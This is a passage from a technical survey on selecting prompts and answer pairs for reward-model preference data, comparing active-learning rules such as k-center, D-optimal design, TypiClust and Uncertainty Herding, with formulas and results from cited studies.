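- If BAL-PM beat both, spreading prompts through the embedding space would have a value of its own.

The ablation without BALD is the closest available test, and its weaker results suggest that uncertainty helps. But that version still favours isolated prompts rather than choosing distinct prompts at random, which could hurt its results because isolated prompts can include nonsense.

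This matters most to a developer whose pool is 100,000 different unlabeled prompts. That pool has no exact repeats, so any saving that came from avoiding them would disappear.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Researchers can directly measure the value of extra answers to the same prompt by fixing the number of labels and varying the number of prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does RLHF Scale?* with 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series they used all the questions and collected 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. So 55,000 solutions could be 5 for each of 11,000 questions or 40 for each of 1,375.

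A reward model trained on each set picked the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. Among sets of equal size, those with more questions consistently led to better picks, and the gap was wider with 64 solutions.

These labels marked whether a solution was correct, so they weren't comparisons and $c(x)$ didn't cancel. The reward model had to learn how likely a typical solution to each question was to be right. With 40 solutions to each of a few questions, it could lower its training loss by memorizing which questions were hard, which doesn't help it rank solutions. Extra prompts may therefore help less with comparisons than they did in this experiment. The experiment also used at least five solutions per question, while most preference data has a single pair per prompt.

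Search engines offer a closer parallel, since they too only have to rank candidates for one query at a time. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) fixed the total number of passages labelled as relevant and compared training with one passage for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third, and four for a quarter. The top results got worse as the number of passages per query rose.

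*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a similar pattern for DPO. Adding unique prompts improved the results, but repeating 64,000 prompts with different answers brought no significant gain and slightly lowered three scores. These extra comparisons increased the total number of labels, so they had even less value than a test with a fixed labeling budget would show. But DPO results have been a poor guide to reward models elsewhere.

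Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, give a formula for the trade-off. They study supervised training, in which a language model learns from example answers. With $N$ random prompts and $K$ random answers to each, the average training loss of a fixed model has variance

$$\frac{V_x}{N}+\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

$V_x$ is how much the average loss differs between prompts, and $V_{y\mid x}$ is how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. Extra answers per prompt shrink only the second term.

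For a fixed number of labels $n=NK$, the variance is $(KV_x+V_{y\mid x})/n$. One answer per prompt ($K=1$) is therefore never worse, and its advantage grows with $V_x$. If $V_x=1$ and $V_{y\mid x}=3$, going from one answer per prompt to five doubles the variance, so 1,000 labels give the same variance as 500 labels with one answer per prompt. If $V_x=0.1$ instead, the variance rises by 13%.

$V_x$ is probably smaller for comparisons than for supervised training on example answers, because the part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels. $V_x$ then reflects only how much the difficulty of judging varies between prompts. This suggests that repeating prompts hurts less with comparisons, but none of these studies measured the difference.

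The answer changes again when a new prompt costs more than another answer. Let $C_p$ be the cost of a prompt and $C_r$ the cost of each answer. Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget $N(C_p+KC_r)$ gives

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{V_{y\mid x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

When the formula is applied to comparisons, $C_p$ can be the time a judge spends reading the prompt. Suppose reading a long post takes four minutes and comparing two summaries of it takes one. With $V_{y\mid x}=3V_x$, the formula gives $K^*\approx3.5$. For the same working time, three or four comparisons per post would give a variance 30% lower than one would. For a one-line question, which takes almost no time to read, one comparison per prompt is better.

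Amin and colleagues also point out that near-duplicate prompts act like extra answers to a single prompt. A pool of 100,000 different strings may therefore count as far fewer than 100,000 prompts toward $N$. This is the best reason to use embeddings after removing exact repeats, since simple text matching can't find paraphrases.

### Choosing the answers and keeping the prompts

Prompts also differ in how varied their answers are. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* estimates this from five answers per prompt. In its DPO tests, high-variance prompts consistently gave better results than random prompts, and low-variance prompts did worse. Choosing high-variance prompts helps because their answers differ more, which in the small example means that $y_1-y_2$ can be large.

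The tests by Melikidze and colleagues better isolate the effect of the answers, because every rule gets the same prompts and one comparison per prompt. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table shows how many points each rule added to a starting score of 29.0 on RewardBench 2, where differences below 2 points are too small to be meaningful. The last column shows the average gap between the judge's scores for the two answers on the UltraFeedback prompts.

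| How the pair is chosen | UltraFeedback, 60,000 prompts | Skywork, 80,000 | Both, 140,000 | Tulu 3, 272,000 | Gap in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 22.3 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0.96 |
| Most uncertain | 29.7 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.51 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 22.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 24.3 | 0.27 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 31.2 | 25.6 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 2.78 |
| Largest plausible gap | 33.9 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 2.59 |
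| Judged best and judged worst of 30 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 3.32 |
| Always the same large and small model | 10.0 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 8.5 | 1.63 |

The choice of answers to compare clearly matters. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap beat random pairs on all four sets, by 2 to 6 points. Pairing two strong answers did worse than random on three sets and about the same on the fourth. Pairing the best and worst of 30 answers did well on all four, but it doesn't save labels because the judge has to score all 30.

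A large gap isn't enough, however. The last rule always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its pairs had a larger average gap than random pairs, but the reward models trained on them were by far the worst. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. The two models' answers probably differ in the same few ways each time, so the labels give little information about other differences. Under this rule, the larger model's answer is also labeled as better without being checked by the judge, so wrong labels may explain some of the deficit.

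They also suggest that random pairs work well for reward models because diversity matters more there than a difference in quality. That fits the results on the Tulu 3 prompts, where random pairs beat all but one of the other rules. But none of the rules maximized diversity, so this explanation hasn't been tested.

The gap-seeking rules also relied on scores predicted by an ensemble built on an existing Skywork reward model, which was already trained on a large amount of preference data. A developer working in a new subject without such a model might get poorer predictions and a smaller advantage over random pairs.

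The table gives a rough idea of how much the prompts matter. With random pairs, the gain ranged from 22.3 to 36.0 points across prompt sets. That 13.7-point difference is larger than the difference between using random pairs and using pairs with the largest plausible gap on any one set. More prompts didn't always help, since adding the Skywork prompts to the UltraFeedback ones left the result about the same. The sets also differ in size and subject, so the range can't be attributed to diversity.

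With the judged best and worst answers, the gain ranged only from 31.8 to 34.4 points across prompt sets, so the choice of prompt set seems to matter much less when the pairs are good. The effect of the pairs is clearest with the Skywork prompts, where random new pairs added 22.3 points and the original pairs added 37.7. The prompts were the same, so they can't explain the difference, but better labels may explain part of it because the original pairs had been curated for reward models.

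In a further test with DPO, Melikidze and colleagues changed which models wrote the answers. Pairing the answer likely to be best with the one likely to be worst improved the average benchmark score by 11.2 points with all 30 models, but by only 1.7 with the 15 largest. The improvement was 9.0 points with the five largest and five smallest, so a small set of models of unequal quality was much more useful than a larger set of good ones. It is unknown whether the same holds for reward models. The effect of choosing prompts and pairs together is also unknown, and they leave it to future work.

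### Comparisons across prompts

The cancellation of $c(x)$ happens only when both answers belong to one prompt. In the comparisons across prompts that Shen and colleagues also tried, $c(x)$ stays in, and the score difference in the small example becomes

$$c(x_1)-c(x_2)+a(y_1-y_2)+b(x_1y_1-x_2y_2)$$

If the two answers are equally technical, the term with $a$ disappears and the result depends on $b$ and the prompts. A single comparison across prompts can therefore point in directions that no comparison within a prompt can. However, the reward model must also learn $c(x)$, which does not help it rank answers to the same prompt.

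Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts raised the number available in each round from 22,500 to about 25 million, though each rule still selected from a random 20,000 of them. With all eight selection rules, labels comparing answers to different prompts usually produced better reward models than the same number of labels comparing answers to the same prompt. The models were still tested on how well they ranked answers to a single prompt. Weighted D-optimal design remained the best rule.

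Entropy sampling improved the most. A likely reason is that two answers to the same prompt often get nearly equal scores because they are nearly identical. The difference vector is then short and the label gives little information, even though the prediction is close to 50%. Two answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still be very different texts, so selecting pairs only because their predictions are close to 50% also produces varied comparisons.

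These labels came from an existing reward model, which gives every answer a score and can therefore compare any two. If that model learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as most do, its training did not determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. Some of the labels would then reflect arbitrary results of training rather than anyone's preference.

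People may find such comparisons hard to make, since it isn't obvious what it means for a recipe to be better than a piece of tax advice. Shen and colleagues argue that such comparisons make sense if people judge all answers on one underlying scale, and that small changes in wording probably don't change that scale. They accept that scores could change sharply from prompt to prompt, and then labels on one prompt would give little information about another. Human judges could settle whether the gain survives, but they would have to agree on these comparisons nearly as often as on ordinary ones.

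## Whether diversity rules waste labels on outliers

K-center selection picks the prompt whose embedding is farthest from those of the prompts already labeled. In a pool of real user messages, that prompt could be a rare and important request or a page of broken characters, and the distance alone doesn't show which.

### How a few isolated prompts use up a small budget

Suppose 95 prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and five outliers sit at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A developer can label six prompts and starts with the one at 0.5. The greedy algorithm then picks the prompt at 50, which is 49.5 away, and next the one at 30, which is 20 from the nearest labeled prompt. It then picks those at 20 and 40, and finally the one at 10. The algorithm has used all five remaining labels on outliers and left 94 of the 95 ordinary prompts unlabeled. A random choice of six prompts would include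 0.3 outliers on average, and none 73% of the time.

The best possible set of six also contains all five outliers, so the greedy shortcut isn't the reason they are picked. Leaving out any one of them would give a covering radius of at least 9, compared with 0.5 when all five are labelled.

A diversity rule can waste at most one label on each outlier, so the waste matters less as the budget grows. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts in a pool are junk, and each is farther from every other prompt than any two ordinary prompts are from each other. If k-center starts from an ordinary prompt, it labels all the junk before it labels a second ordinary prompt.

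| Labels bought | Spent on junk by k-center | Spent on junk by random selection, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 499 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Real embeddings are unlikely to separate junk this cleanly. The result also depends on the junk being scattered. If the 1,000 junk prompts formed one tight clump, k-center could cover them all with a single label, and random selection would waste more labels.

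Rules based on determinants also favour outliers, partly because they favour long difference vectors. In unweighted D-optimal design, the gain from a comparison is $z^\top M^{-1}z$, which grows with the square of the length of the difference vector $z$. If $M$ is the identity matrix, a vector of length 1 doubles the determinant and one of length 3 multiplies it by ten. This makes sense when the linear model is right, since a bigger difference between two answers gives more information about the weights. But a difference vector can also be long because one of the answers is gibberish.

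Once the design has labelled that long vector, $M$ has the value 10 in its direction. A second vector of length 3 along the same line then has a gain of only 0.9, so a vector of length 1 in a new direction, with a gain of 1, is chosen first. The design therefore labels about one such outlier per direction, but in an embedding with thousands of dimensions, that can still put many labels on junk.

The weighted design gives some protection against outliers because it multiplies the gain by $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as predictions become more confident, and long vectors often come with confident predictions. If tripling the length raises the predicted score difference from 1 to 3, then $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.197 to 0.045, and the longer vector's advantage drops from a factor of nine to about two. If the model predicts 50% for both comparisons, the advantage remains a factor of nine.

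### Junk, rare requests and dangerous ones

Whether labelling outliers is a waste depends on what they are. At least four kinds can turn up in a pool of prompts:

- Garbled text, such as a document whose characters were corrupted in conversion.
- Prompts that no judge can assess, such as "Is my second draft better?" with neither draft attached.
- Rare but legitimate requests, such as one in Faroese for help with a letter to a landlord.
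- Rare and dangerous requests, such as one for a poison made from household products.

Labels on garbled text and on prompts nobody can assess are mostly wasted because the verdicts are close to random. A few may still be useful, since a chatbot will receive such messages and should learn to ask what the user meant.

Rare requests that a judge can assess, especially dangerous ones, may be the whole reason for wanting coverage. Suppose requests for poisons make up 0.01% of use, and a bad answer to one does 1,000 times as much harm as a bad answer to an ordinary prompt. Weighted by harm, these requests count for about 9% of use, yet a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing one. *AMPO* (2025) makes a similar argument about answers. It selects several bad answers to each prompt for training, with at least one from every cluster, because the smallest clusters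 may be "infrequent yet highly problematic for alignment".

A rule that uses only distances can't tell the Faroese letter from the corrupted document if both lie 0.8 from their nearest neighbours. A language model that handles Faroese poorly may even embed the letter much as it embeds noise. Whether a prompt is worth labelling depends on whether a person could compare two answers to it, how often such prompts come up in use, and how much harm a mistake would do, and distances don't measure any of these.

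Uncertainty estimates don't solve the problem either, at least at first. An ensemble can detect label noise once its members have trained on similar prompts with unpredictable labels. A scattered outlier has no similar prompts, so the ensemble can't detect that the outlier's label would be random.

### Hard questions that cluster together

The best-known study of outliers in active learning, *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. It used five models and four data sets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The methods included uncertainty rules, BALD and three versions of k-center, which measured distance between questions, images, or the two combined. Almost none of the eight improved on random selection, and some did worse.

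To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the entire labelled pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, that confidence started low and stayed low. They read 100 of these questions from each of two data sets and sorted them all into recognizable groups. Some questions required reading text in the image or knowing facts that the image didn't show. Others needed several steps of reasoning or were ambiguous, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

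The uncertainty rules and BALD picked many of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only when few hard ones were left. Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the hardest questions from the pool and repeated the experiments. When they removed half the pool, the selection methods were two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still when they removed 10%.

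The experiment is good evidence that unlearnable items can cancel the benefit of selection, but the researchers' method of cleaning the pool isn't a remedy. They identified the hard questions with a model trained on all the labels, which a developer wouldn't have. They also had to remove many more questions than the hard group to get the full gain.

The result is also weaker evidence against k-center than against uncertainty rules, because the outliers formed large groups and k-center is most vulnerable to isolated points. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that k-center kept choosing these questions because the model never learned a useful representation of them. That is plausible, but they chart selections only for an uncertainty rule and BALD, not for k-center.

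Which examples models can't learn also changes over time. Later models read text in images well, so one of these groups would no longer be unlearnable. Among preference prompts, the closest equivalent is questions of pure taste, because judges will still disagree about them however good the reward model becomes.

### What is known about preference data

Melo and colleagues, whose BAL-PM rule favours prompts unlike those already labelled, warn that it may give high scores to nonsensical prompts if those are scattered through the embedding space instead of gathered in one region. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for seeing new things stays in front of a screen of static because every frame is new. They expect the problem to shrink as language models produce better embeddings, but they don't report how many nonsensical prompts their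 rule selected. BAL-PM still beat random selection on Reddit posts, so any nonsensical prompts it selected there didn't cancel the benefit.

Preference data contains bad prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of public preference data sets, rated prompts on a scale that goes down to "very poor". It also scored the answers with an independent reward model, which gave the rejected answer the higher score in a non-negligible number of cases. Those disagreements may come from labelling errors or from errors by the reward model.

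Nobody seems to have measured how much outliers harm a reward model under different selection rules. Most direct tests, such as those by Shen and colleagues, used prompts from established preference data sets, which are probably cleaner than a raw log of user messages. Qi and colleagues' test of k-center also used such a large labeling budget that outliers would have done much damage only if they were common.

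A direct test would add known junk and known rare requests to a clean pool, count how many of each a rule selects, and train a reward model on the selected prompts. K-center and unweighted D-optimal design select prompts without using labels, so a developer can do the counting for them on any pool by running the rule and reading the first hundred prompts it picks.

### Leaving some prompts uncovered

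The smallest change to k-center is to let it ignore some of the pool. Sener and Savarese limit the number of items that may stay outside the covering radius. Their program picks a trial radius and uses a solver to check whether the budget is enough to cover all the other items within it. It then tries smaller or larger radii until it finds the smallest one that works. In a test on 50,000 images, the solver took about four minutes, compared with two seconds for the greedy algorithm.

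In the example with 100 prompts, a limit of five lets the rule ignore all five outliers. It can then put all six labels between 0 and 1, which reduces the radius to about 0.1.

The limit on outliers is hard to choose. Sener and Savarese set it at 0.01% of the unlabelled pool, or five images in 50,000. In a pool of 100,000 prompts with 1,000 scattered pieces of junk, the same setting would let the method ignore only ten of them. As Moser and colleagues point out, the share of outliers is often unknown in advance, and most selection methods were developed assuming clean data. The small gain in accuracy that Sener and Savarese found over the greedy algorithm may have nothing to do with outliers, because their method also used an exact solver.

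Raising the limit on how many prompts can be left uncovered weakens k-center's guarantee that every prompt is close to a labeled one. The rule leaves out whichever prompts are hardest to cover, and a rare dangerous request is as hard to cover as a corrupted document.

### Labelling the crowded regions first

ProbCover, which Yehuda and colleagues proposed for small budgets, fixes the radius and repeatedly picks the item with the most uncovered items within that radius. With a radius of 0.1 in the example, a prompt in the crowd can cover 19 prompts including itself, while an outlier covers only itself. The rule therefore picks outliers only after it has covered nearly all of the crowd. In an illustration with 600 points and five labels, Yehuda and colleagues show k-center choosing only outliers and ProbCover choosing points in dense regions.

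To choose the radius, Yehuda and colleagues sort the pool into as many clusters as there are classes. They then take the largest radius at which at least 95% of the items have only members of their own cluster within that radius. This works for images of ten kinds of object, but the two labels of a comparison depend on the order of the answers, so a developer would have to cluster the pool some other way, such as by topic.

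TypiClust, which Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, introduced, instead looks for typical items. An item's typicality is one divided by its average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours, with $K=20$ in their experiments:

$$\text{Typicality}(x)=\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert x-x_i\rVert\Big)^{-1}$$

In the example, a prompt in the middle of the crowd has a typicality of about 17, and the one at 50 has a typicality of 0.02. Taking the most typical items in the whole pool would produce a batch of near-copies, so TypiClust first divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels. It then takes the most typical item from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. Hacohen and colleagues found that taking random items from each cluster did worse, as did taking typical items without clustering.

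However, the clustering step can still lead TypiClust to select outliers. Suppose the 100 example prompts are divided into six clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that minimizes squared distances within clusters. Ideally, k-means puts the whole crowd in one cluster and each outlier in its own. The crowd already has a label at 0.5, so TypiClust as described would use the other five labels on the outliers, exactly as k-center does. A minimum cluster size would prevent this but would also exclude any rare request with too few neighbours.

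A simpler way to use clusters is to label the same number of prompts from each. With 100 clusters and 1,000 labels, each cluster would get ten, which limits a cluster of junk to 1% of the labels and still guarantees ten for a small but legitimate topic. The guarantee holds only if the topic has its own cluster. A handful of prompts about poisons may end up in a large cluster about cleaning products, and the ten prompts labeled from that cluster will probably not include them.

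Sener and Savarese object to density-based selection in general. They tested a rule that labels the centres of clusters and found it ineffective. They attributed this to the rule missing the tails of the data, since an initial random sample already covers the crowded regions well. The objection is strong when the developer already has many random labels, as they did, but weak when there are none.

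### Typical prompts at first, unusual ones later

Hacohen and colleagues argue that small and large budgets need opposite rules. In their model, the pool contains an easy kind of item and a hard kind, and the learner studies each separately. In one of their examples, the easy kind makes up 80% of the pool and its error falls as $e^{-m_1}$ after $m_1$ labels, while the error on the hard kind falls only as $e^{-0.1m_2}$. The overall error is

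$$0.8\,e^{-m_1}+0.2\,e^{-0.1m_2}$$

If the prompts labeled so far were chosen at random, the table shows how much one more label of each kind would reduce this error. Labels are measured in arbitrary units.

| Labels so far | Gain from an easy label | Gain from a hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

At the start, an easy label is worth 40 times as much as a hard one. Their values are equal after about 4.7 labels, and by ten labels a hard label is worth 61 times as much as an easy one. If typical items are the easy ones, a developer should label them first and unusual ones later.

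The model assumes that enough labels will eventually remove the error on hard items, but this isn't true of garbled text. If judges decide by coin flip, the error stays at 50% however many labels the developer buys, so the labels don't help. The argument for labeling unusual items when the budget is large therefore applies to rare requests but not to garbled text.

The most striking result at a small budget is on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A method that also learns from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy with only ten labelled images, chosen by TypiClust. Hacohen and colleagues give this as an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. Part of the improvement arises because ten random photographs from ten equal classes contain only about 6.5 of the classes on average, and a classifier can hardly learn a class it has never seen. A reward model has no such classes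 to miss, so it would probably gain less.

Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, tested how the rules change with budget and proposed one that adapts. It picks the set $S$ that maximizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}U(x_n)\,\max_{x'\in S}k_\sigma(x_n,x')$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $U$ is the model's uncertainty about an item, and $k_\sigma$ is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 over a distance of about $\sigma$. A prompt with many close neighbours is credited with reducing uncertainty about all of them, whereas an outlier is credited only for itself.

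When labels are few, Bae and colleagues adjust the model's confidence to match its real accuracy. This makes $U$ nearly the same everywhere, so the rule selects mainly for coverage. They also set $\sigma$ to the smallest distance between two labelled items, which shrinks as labels accumulate. Eventually each item covers little besides itself, and the rule becomes uncertainty sampling.

The table shows each rule's gain or loss in percentage points compared with random selection. MaxHerding, which Bae and colleagues had proposed earlier, is the rule whose coverage fades gradually. The margin rule picks items whose top two predicted labels are closest in probability.

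| Rule | CIFAR-10, low budget | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, high | ImageNet, low | ImageNet, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −6.6 | −12 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

Labelling typical items improved accuracy at low budgets and reduced it at high ones, most of all on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Uncertainty Herding beat random selection at every budget on all five data sets in the study. K-center did worse than random selection throughout, which conflicts with Yehuda and colleagues' finding that it helps at high budgets. The embedding may be one reason, since Yehuda and colleagues' high-budget test measured distance with a classifier already trained on 5,000 labelled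 images.

Unusual items can be useful at high budgets, even though K-center fails there. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reversed TypiClust so that it chose the least typical items. This beat random selection when labels were plentiful, though other rules did better.

Unusual items can also help at a small budget when they are real examples of something rare. That could explain why k-center succeeded in the competition on bird and whale calls, since an unusual clip in a mostly empty recording may well have been a call.

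Nobody has established how many labels a reward model's budget can include before it stops being small. Bae and colleagues set the boundaries in their tests by hand. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* offers a procedure for deciding which kind of rule fits the current budget, by comparing selections of typical examples and of unusual examples with random selections. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce the procedure and got inconsistent estimates.

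Uncertainty Herding also protects less against outliers as the budget grows. Once each prompt covers only itself, a prompt that no judge can assess can score highly, because $U$ usually comes from the margin rule, which doesn't distinguish noise from lack of data.

### Filtering the pool first

Moser and colleagues recommend treating outlier removal as an essential part of selection, especially when the budget is a small share of the pool. For prompts, a developer could ask a language model whether each one is intelligible and whether a person could compare two answers to it. These questions bear directly on whether a label would be useful, while distance does not. If judges have a "cannot assess" button, they can catch bad prompts that the filter misses and lose only the time it takes to read them. K-center would then have to count each rejected prompt as covered, or it might select a very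 similar one.

*When Data is the Algorithm* keeps only comparisons that have a high-quality prompt and a recorded preference that matches an existing reward model's ranking. A developer can check the prompt's quality before buying a label, but can check for agreement only afterward. Filtering by agreement also removes the labels that would correct that model's mistakes.

The main risk of filtering is that it may remove legitimate material that looks unusual. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this for web pages in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, using language models with 1.1 billion parameters. They selected 40% of the pages with a popular quality filter and, separately, 40% with a greedy determinant rule. The table gives average accuracy on seven language tasks and the number of bits the model needed per byte of program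 code, where lower is better.

| Web pages used for training | Accuracy on language tasks | Bits per byte of code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |
| Determinant rule | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| Quality filter | 50.2% | 2.67 |

The filter was best for general language but worse than the determinant rule for code. The gap in code remained when Ma and colleagues added a separate collection of programs to the data from both methods, and they conclude that the filter discards too many pages related to code. The filter still beat random selection for both language and code, so the harm from discarding code pages was small compared with the benefit of removing bad ones.

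Filtering out garbled text could do more harm with preference prompts, because the filter may discard attempts to get past a chatbot's safety training, which people sometimes disguise with odd characters or a cipher. Developers can keep these prompts by checking rejected prompts separately for harmful intent, or by collecting them on purpose instead of relying on a selection rule to find them.

### Making every vector the same length

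A developer using a determinant rule can scale every vector to length 1, as Ma and colleagues do with their page embeddings. A comparison whose vector was three times as long as another's then loses its ninefold advantage.

Scaling difference vectors has a drawback that scaling page embeddings doesn't. A short difference vector suggests that two answers are nearly identical, so labeling the pair would give little information. Scaling removes this signal, so the rule may select pairs that differ only in punctuation. Capping the length instead avoids most of this problem. With a cap of 1.5, the vector of length 3 counts for 2.25 instead of 9, and vectors shorter than 1.5 are unchanged.

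Neither scaling nor a cap helps with an outlier that points in an unusual direction. Suppose, leaving out the factor $p(1-p)$, that $M$ starts as the identity and the developer has labelled 100 comparisons of length 1, spread evenly over ten directions. $M$ is then 11 in each of those directions and still 1 in all the others. A familiar comparison scores 1/11, while a garbled one of the same length in a new direction scores 1, which is eleven times as high.

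## Which prompts the reward model must generalize to

Whether one selection rule gives a reward model that generalizes better than another depends on what the model has to generalize to. In an invented example, 90% of the prompts in a pool are common and 10% are rare. A developer trains one reward model on a random sample and another on equal numbers of common and rare prompts, with these error rates:

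| Test prompts | Random labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Common only | 20% | 22% |
| Rare only | 40% | 30% |
| The pool's own mix, 90 to 10 | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| An even mix | 30% | 26% |

Labeling a random sample of prompts works better when the test has the same mix of prompts as the pool, but a balanced sample works better when the test has an even mix of rare and common prompts. The two do equally well when rare prompts make up one sixth of the test. If an error on a rare prompt does twice the harm of an error on a common one, labeling a balanced sample leads to slightly less harm overall, even on the pool's own mix.

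### New prompts like the pool

When the test prompts resemble the pool, a diversity rule improves the average only if its gains on rare prompts exceed its losses on common ones, weighted by frequency. In the example, it gains 10 points on a tenth of the prompts and loses 2 points on the rest, so the average falls by 0.8 points. The theory behind k-center selection and D-optimal design doesn't rule out such a loss. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, for instance, limits the largest variance in the pool, not the average.

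Even when the target is the pool's own mix of prompts, a random sample isn't necessarily the best choice. Suppose 10% of the pool's prompts are rare, labels on common prompts don't improve the reward model on rare ones, and the avoidable error on each kind is one divided by its share of the labels. If $s$ is the share of labels that go to rare prompts, the average error over the pool is $0.9/(1-s)+0.1/s$. Random selection ($s=0.1$) and balanced selection ($s=0.5$) both give 2, while the minimum is 1.6, at $s=0.25$. Under these assumptions, a developer should oversample rare prompts moderately. The argument gets weaker as the two kinds of prompts have more in common.

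The pool is also a record of past prompts. If rare prompts grow from 10% to 20% of use after the labels come in, the balanced sample in the table becomes the better choice. A developer with logs from two different months can check how fast the mix is changing.

### Unfamiliar kinds of prompt

Variety should matter more when the test prompts come from a different source than the labeled ones. Consistent with this, BAL-PM reduced the number of labels needed by more on news articles than on Reddit posts. But a selection rule can only choose prompts that are in the pool. If the pool contains only Reddit posts, the reward model's performance on tax forms depends on how well it generalizes from those posts.

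Prompts can also be unfamiliar because they call for a different kind of answer on a familiar subject. *RMGAP*, the benchmark that pairs answers in four styles with prompts to suit each, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items. The best, a 235-billion-parameter language model asked to rank all four answers, picked the right one 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model did almost as well. It scored higher on chat (56%) than on reasoning (42%), perhaps because mathematical derivations leave less room for differences in style.

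Rewording the prompts was also enough to change many of the reward models' rankings. Across three wordings of the same request, the Skywork model ranked the four answers identically 58% of the time, and the 235-billion-parameter model only 16% of the time. This test is strict, because swapping just the two worst answers counts as a failure.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in *RMGAP*, so real users' requests may be easier or harder. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a higher score leads to a better chatbot. Still, it suggests that a developer with many kinds of users should check that the labelled prompts vary in audience and purpose as well as subject.

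### Answers from the optimized policy

Even if the prompts stay the same, a language model's answers change as it trains against the reward model, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its own training data. Researchers who study the theory of learning from fixed preference data call the language model a policy, and they study how well the labelled comparisons cover the answers it gives after optimization.

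Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the case where the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over the $n$ labelled comparisons, $\bar\phi_*$ the average embedding of the best policy's answers, and $v$ any fixed reference vector. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ a cautious way of using the labels loses no more true score than

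$$A\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}\;\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_*-v)\big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a constant that depends on how lopsided verdicts can be. The method is cautious in that it rates each policy by the lowest average score consistent with the labels.

The last factor measures coverage. Suppose the labelled answers differ a lot in accuracy but hardly at all in flattery, with an average squared difference of 1 in accuracy and 0.001 in flattery. The factor is 1 if the best policy's answers differ from the reference only in accuracy, but about 32 if they differ by the same amount in flattery, and the same guarantee then takes 1,000 times as many labels. Adding prompts on new subjects doesn't help if the two answers to each prompt are equally flattering.

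Zhu and colleagues also give an example, with one prompt and four possible answers, in which the ordinary method fails no matter how many labels it gets. Each embedding has three numbers, one of which is always zero and doesn't affect the scores. The true weights on the other two are −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Embedding | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
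| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Judges compare answer 1 with answer 2 in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons, and answer 2 with answer 3 in the other. Answer 2 is much worse than answer 3 but has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins and there are many other labels, the reward model gives the first number a positive weight and ranks answer 1 or 2 highest. A policy that picks the highest-ranked answer then loses at least 1.0 in true score, and more comparisons of answers 1 and 2 never correct the mistake.

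The cautious method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, because it discounts any advantage supported by only one label. It can favour answer 4, which no judge has seen, because answer 4 differs from answer 3 in the same way that answer 1 differs from answer 2. The labels therefore have to cover the directions in which the policy's answers differ, but they needn't include the answers themselves.

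When collecting new labels, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two answers whose difference vector the existing data covers worst. This is the greedy rule for unweighted D-optimal design. Their theory therefore supports diversity specifically in difference vectors. If scores aren't weighted sums, their error bound includes a term that never vanishes, however many labels the developer buys.

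### How far a policy can move

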